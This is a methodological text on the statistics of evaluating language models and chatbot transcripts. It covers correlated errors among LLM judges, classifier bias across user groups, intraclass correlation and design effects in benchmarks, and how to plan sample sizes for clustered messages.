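Researchers often use several models in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested whether they do in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items in the main test came from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human labels per item. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

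For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors across items. The average was 0.391, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent judges. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with a prediction of about 0.02%.

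Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous items, where the human majority is not clearly right. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated. People's errors were less correlated than the models', with ten human labels equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones.

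More capable judges do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were equivalent to only 1.4. The frontier models were much more accurate than the small models on a general benchmark, but the few errors they made were often the same. On a safety dataset, the three models had an average accuracy of 71%, and their majority vote had an accuracy of 68%.

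Hossain and colleagues also show how using multiple judges can lead to pseudoreplication. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes but only 100 independent comparisons. In the worst category, a test that treated the votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of resampled datasets, compared with 52% for a test that used the pair as the unit.

Varying the prompt adds little if the underlying model stays the same. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

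### Agreement and accuracy

A judge that always picked the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent but useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found a milder form of this problem in two of the judges they tested, which had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but favored one position enough to move their verdicts more than ten percentage points from an even split.

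High agreement between judges can be uninformative when one label is much more common than the other. Two judges who each call 97% of replies safe, choosing at random, will agree about 94% of the time and have a Cohen's kappa of about zero. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports real cases of high raw agreement with chance-corrected agreement near zero.

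Judge k's numerical score can be written as the true score plus b + e_k, where b is a bias that all the judges share and e_k is independent noise. Averaging the scores of K judges divides the variance of the noise by K but leaves b unchanged. If the four judges in the persona-drift experiment all mistook ordinary chattiness for a symptom of ADHD, their average would contain the same mistake.

Human labels can reveal a bias that automated raters share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four language models judged whether replies to medical questions acknowledged that important details were missing. On a sample of 50 replies, the models approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. Every model was more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the size of the bias depends on which clinician is right, and adding more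 language models to the panel could not settle that.

### Errors that differ between users

If a classifier's error rates are known, researchers can correct the rate it reports. Let π be the true rate, Se the sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and Sp the specificity (the share of other messages it leaves unflagged). The expected flagged rate is p = Se × π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π), and solving for π gives

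π = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with Se and Sp estimated from human-labelled examples. Both must describe the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that its illustration mixes two levels, because it applies a sensitivity measured on patterns of failure to a rate over turns.

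The formula also assumes that the classifier has the same error rates for all users. Suppose two groups of users each express delusions in 5% of their messages, and the classifier catches 80% of these in both groups. One group often writes about signs from God, which the classifier tends to mislabel as delusions.

| | Other users | Users who write about signs from God |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% |
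| False-positive rate | 1% | 5% |
| Flagged rate | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Rate after correcting with the average false-positive rate (3%) | 2.5% | 7.5% |

The classifier creates a false difference between the groups, and correcting for its average error rate makes that difference larger. Collecting more messages would only make it more statistically significant. A mixed-effects model would not remove it either, because a random intercept for each user absorbs stable classifier errors along with real differences in behaviour.

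There is evidence that classifiers of offensive language make more errors for some groups than for others. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. However, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested whether language models predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others' on three datasets, and none of its 21 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. The groups consisted of raters, not the people who wrote the messages, so the result is only indirect evidence about chatbot users.

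To find out whether errors differ between users, a validation sample needs several users and several messages from each. Suppose researchers can check 400 harmless messages by hand. Messages from a single user can't show how users differ. One message from each of 400 users would give a good estimate of the average error rate, but wouldn't show whether some users have persistently high error rates. With ten messages from each of 40 users and an ICC of 0.1, the variance in the number of errors per user would be 1.9 times what it would be if the classifier had the same error rate for every user (1 + 9 × 0.1). The validation sample for the 19 chat logs had only 20 messages per code, or about one per participant, so it could not show whether error rates differed between users.

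A comparison between groups needs enough users in each group and enough true cases to estimate sensitivity as well as specificity. If only 1% of messages are true cases, 400 random messages will contain about four. Researchers can include extra flagged messages from each user if they give these less weight when calculating error rates. They should also resample whole users to calculate confidence intervals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare comments from peer reviewers. It resampled whole papers to estimate the flagged rate but treated its 164 hand-labelled pairs as independent.

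Messages checked by the same person also form a cluster. If one rater labels all the messages from one group and a stricter rater labels those from the other, the difference between the raters will look like a classifier error. Having every rater label messages from both groups avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove a bias that the raters share with the classifier. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect, so some of the classifiers' bias probably came from the human labels.

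## How strong clustering is and how much data to collect

Few studies of chatbot transcripts report an intraclass correlation (ICC, written ρ), and the near-zero value for conversations in PRISM-X is unreliable. Anyone planning a new study therefore has to borrow a value or guess one. For messages grouped by user, 0.1 looks low, at least for some behaviours. Under simple assumptions, ρ is at least 0.11 for signs of psychosis or mania, based on OpenAI's prevalence figures, and at least 0.12 for romantic messages, based on the logs of the 19 harmed users.

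### Measured clustering in model evaluations

Researchers who test models on fixed sets of questions have measured clustering more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated clustered standard errors for three benchmarks with grouped questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, and squaring this ratio gives a design effect of 9.3. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

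*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger clustering, with an ICC of 0.896. Its benchmark tests whether models can recommend repairs for industrial equipment, and software generated the 5,180 main questions from only 118 expert-written rules. The design effect is about 40, which gives an effective sample size of about 130.

Other figures in the paper suggest a design effect closer to 10. If ρ were 0.9, a model with 75% accuracy overall would get nearly every question right for some rules and nearly every question wrong for others, and the standard deviation of its accuracy across rules would be about 41 percentage points. The reported standard deviation is 22 points. Confidence intervals based on rule averages are only 3.2 times as wide as those based on single questions. Both figures imply a ρ of 0.2 to 0.25 and an effective sample size of roughly 500. The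 0.896 may be the reliability of a rule's average over all its questions, which would be 0.92 for 44 questions at ρ = 0.2.

Clustering still matters a lot at the lower value. For the two leading models, a test on single questions gives p = 0.15, while a test on rule averages gives p = 0.51.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt and choose between two models' replies, is at the other extreme. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, clustered these judgments by prompt and found that the standard errors did not change (the median ratio was 1.000). This is because over 99.9% of the clusters contained a single judgment, and the design effect is 1 when m = 1, whatever the value of ρ. Lee concludes that inconclusive comparisons result from small differences between models and not from dependence between judgments, but the test supports this only for dependence through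 shared prompts. Lee did not cluster by voter, so the test does not account for dependence between votes by the same person, who may, for example, always prefer the longer reply.

The contrast mostly comes from how people wrote the prompts and how often they reused them. Arena users typed new prompts for their own purposes, whereas software expanded each DiagnosticIQ rule into dozens of variants. Sampling several answers to the same prompt has the same effect as using variants. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, and the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. The table also includes GSM-Symbolic (a set of maths templates), from Qiu, and MMLU-Pro (a test of general knowledge), from *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026). The ICCs for RACE-H,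 MGSM, DROP and DiagnosticIQ are approximate, inferred from the published standard errors or intervals.

| Data | Cluster | Average cluster size | ICC | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Prompt, for one pair of models | 1 | Cannot be estimated | 1.0 |
| RACE-H | Passage | 3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, difference between two models | Subject | 859 | 0.001 (median) | 1.9 (median) |
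| MGSM | Problem in ten languages | 10 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic, ten variants per template | Template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| DROP | Passage | 16 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| DiagnosticIQ | Rule | 44 | 0.2 | 10 |

A design effect for an average score does not apply to a comparison of models on the same prompts, where differences between prompts largely cancel. Widening the error bars by that design effect would correct them in the wrong direction. The design effect for a comparison depends on the ICC of the difference between the models' scores. In MMLU-Pro, this ICC was tiny for most of the nine pairs of models, but in one pair the gap came mainly from particular subjects, and the ICC of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5.

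### When clustered data need no adjustment

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2023) argues that the decision to cluster should depend on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatment, rather than on correlation within clusters, the usual reason given. Wages are correlated among people of the same gender or age, for example, yet economists cluster by state and not by gender. Clustering is appropriate if researchers sampled some clusters from a larger population, or if treatment assignment was correlated within clusters. If neither is true, the ordinary standard errors are correct even when clustering would change them.

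Their 2017 draft illustrates this with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by one point in half of the clusters and lowers it by one point in the other half. The simulation gives each person a 50% chance of treatment, then samples 1% of the population at random. The ordinary 95% confidence intervals have about the right coverage, but the clustered standard errors are more than ten times as large as the ordinary ones. They are too large because they allow for the possibility that another sample would contain different clusters with different effects, when every sample contains people from all 100.

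The same simulation shows that checking the data for correlation cannot settle whether to cluster the standard errors. The within-cluster correlation was only 0.001 for both the residuals and the treatment, yet clustering changed the standard errors enormously.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's replies were sycophantic last week, and its classifier makes no errors.

| Data | Appropriate standard error |
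|---|---|
| Every reply to every user | Zero, because nothing was left to chance |
| 100,000 replies, each drawn at random from the whole platform | Ordinary |
| Every reply to 1,000 randomly drawn users | Clustered by user |

The second row matches Anthropic's sample of 1.5 million conversations in that the team also drew conversations one by one. In the third row, a new draw would bring in different users. The usual clustered formula also assumes that the sampled users are a small part of the population. If the company drew half of its users, the true standard error would be √(1 − 0.5), or 71%, of what the formula gives.

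Random assignment can require clustered standard errors even when the data cover the whole population. If the company gives half of its users a warmer chatbot and analyses every reply, the ordinary standard error for the effect of warmth is too small, because a different assignment would move all of a user's replies from one group to the other together.

Qiu gives a real example using MATH-500, a set of maths problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each simulated test used problems from only 12 of the combinations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time, and widening them by the design effect raised this to 95%. When every test had the same mix of combinations, the ordinary intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. The combinations still differed just as much in difficulty, but those differences no longer made scores vary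 between tests.

Academic studies of transcripts can rarely use this exemption, because researchers recruit a few users to learn about many others. Companies can use it for statements about their own traffic in a given week, but not for claims about how people use chatbots in general. For those general claims, even clustered error bars would reflect only differences between users, not differences between platforms or years.

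### The best number of messages per user

A study that samples users has to choose between recruiting more people and labelling more messages from each. Let c_u be the cost of recruiting a user and c_m the cost of labelling a message. A budget B then pays for k = B/(c_u + m × c_m) users with m messages each. The variance of the overall mean, (s²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], can also be written as (s²/k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]. Substituting for k gives

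variance = (s²/B) × (c_u + m × c_m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m].

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only two terms that depend on m. One is m × c_m × ρ, which grows with m, and the other is c_u × (1 − ρ)/m, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives

m = √((c_u/c_m) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives an equivalent formula for medical trials. The formula does not depend on the budget, so a study with more money should recruit more users and keep m the same.

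If a user costs $50, a message costs $0.10 and ρ is 0.2, the best m is √(500 × 4), or about 45. The table shows what $5,000 would buy at these prices.

| Messages per user | Users | Total messages | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98 | 980 | 350 |
| 20 | 96 | 1,920 | 400 |
| 45 | 91 | 4,095 | 418 |
| 100 | 83 | 8,300 | 399 |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 248 |
| 4,500 | 10 | 45,000 | 50 |

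The last row has eleven times as many messages as the best design but only an eighth of the effective sample size. But any m from 20 to 100 messages per user is within 5% of the best result, so a rough guess at ρ is enough to choose m. The formula gives 97 messages if ρ is 0.05 and 22 if it is 0.5. Prices can affect the best m as much as ρ does. If people label the messages at $2 each, the best m at ρ = 0.2 falls to 10.

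The calculation assumes that researchers pick the messages at random from each user's log. Forty-five consecutive messages from one conversation would probably be more alike and so provide less information. The calculation also applies only to an average over messages. Researchers need complete logs to find out how many users ever received a dangerous reply, and complete conversations to find out how a chatbot's behavior changes over a long conversation. In both cases, they have to accept a smaller effective sample size for the average.

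The same trade-off arises when researchers write prompts instead of recruiting users. Miller considers a benchmark in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

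### Estimating clustering from a pilot

The number of users a study needs depends much more on ρ than on the number of messages per user. Suppose researchers want to estimate a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points, which requires an effective sample size of 323. With 45 messages per user, they need 23 users if ρ is 0.05, 71 if it is 0.2 and 134 if it is 0.4.

Small pilot studies estimate ρ badly. If the true value is 0.2 and users' rates are roughly normally distributed, a pilot with eight users and 50 messages each will usually give an estimate between 0.04 and 0.38. Researchers using that estimate would plan for anywhere from about 20 to 130 users. With 30 users in the pilot, the estimate would usually fall between 0.11 and 0.29, and the planned number of users would still range from about 40 to 100. Collecting more messages per user would barely help, because the estimate's precision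 depends mainly on the number of users. According to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, the average pilot for a cluster randomised medical trial has just eight clusters.

Qiu tested this kind of planning on language-model benchmarks. A GSM-Symbolic test of 100 problems can use 100 templates once each or 10 templates ten times each. Over repeated draws, the standard deviation of one model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10. Qiu then tried to predict this loss of precision from a pilot on other questions. With a pilot of 15 original questions, the standard deviation was typically predicted to grow by a factor of 3.49, and it grew by a factor of 3.52 on the remaining questions.

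Individual pilots were less accurate than this suggests. With 15 questions, 90% of the errors were between −11% and +16%, but with six questions the range was −38% to +20%. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources.

The accurate predictions also depended on correcting for the finite number of templates. The usual formula, √(1 + 9 × 0.74), predicted an increase by a factor of only 2.77 because it leaves out this correction. A test with 100 templates uses a large share of those available, which makes its score unusually stable. The same correction applies when a company samples half of its users.

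Earlier results can replace a pilot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and many AI systems have published results on it. Data from three earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for other systems with a median error of 1%. But ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across systems, so the prediction could be quite inaccurate for any particular one. Qiu warns that a ρ estimated for one model may not apply to another.

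For transcript research, the closest equivalent is an earlier study of the same behaviour in similar users. Moore and colleagues could publish ρ for each of the 28 codes in their study of 19 users' chat logs without releasing any text. Estimates from 19 users would be rough, but later studies could combine them with their own.

### Coverage when clusters are few or small

An external estimate of ρ is most valuable when a study has too few clusters to estimate the variation between them. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two software projects and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole projects. These intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With a single project they never did, because every resample contained the same project. Ordinary intervals widened by a design effect from earlier systems contained the true score 94% to 95% of the time with either one or two projects.

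*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors.) The simulation gave each group of questions its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall rate. On small benchmarks, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave intervals with the right coverage. One reason is that both standard errors are zero when a model answers every question correctly, so the interval implies certainty even after only ten questions.

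Only a Bayesian analysis that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. It used the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for red-team tests with no failures. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the analysis assumed the same distributions that generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than CLT-based ones.

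Classifier validation studies are often small and clustered too. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated validation samples in which each person had written several texts. Confidence intervals were accurate only when they used the effective sample size instead of the number of texts, and a t distribution with the right degrees of freedom. Anglin also compared the cluster bootstrap, which resamples people and keeps all their texts, with the hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate when people had written a moderate number of texts, but its intervals were too wide when they had written only a few.

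### Four ways to analyse clustered messages

The table compares four common analyses for data in which messages belong to users.

| Analysis | What it estimates | Main assumptions | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each user's messages, then analyse the averages | Per-user mean rate | Users are independent, and their averages are roughly normal or numerous | The question is about the pooled rate, or many users have too few messages for a stable average |
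| Clustered standard errors | Pooled rate or regression coefficient | Users are independent, numerous and similar in size | There are few users, one user dominates, or every label is the same |
| Resampling whole users | Almost any statistic, including medians and classifier scores | The sampled users represent the population | There are few users, or only one or two show the behaviour |
| Mixed-effects model | Effects for a given user, and differences between users | The random effects have the right structure and distribution, and are unrelated to the predictors | The model omits a random slope that matters, there are few users, or a predictor mixes within-user and between-user differences |

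For a simple rate, few methods improve on averaging by user. If the 91 users in the budget example each supply 45 messages, the first two methods give the same estimate and almost the same standard error, and resampling users should give similar results. When users supply very different numbers of messages, the first two methods estimate different quantities, so researchers should choose between them before looking at the results.

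Averaging can also answer some questions about change if the analyst fits a slope for each user and compares the slopes, as in the simpler check for the persona-drift experiment. Mixed-effects models are more useful when users have uneven amounts of data or when the groupings are crossed. They also require the most decisions from the analyst, and the software will usually produce a standard error even if one of those decisions is wrong.

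With around 20 users or fewer, none of the four methods is reliable in its basic form. Clustered standard errors need a small-sample correction such as CR2, and a mixed-effects model needs priors or an outside estimate of how much users vary. Averaging by user only requires using a t distribution, as long as no single user's average is extreme.
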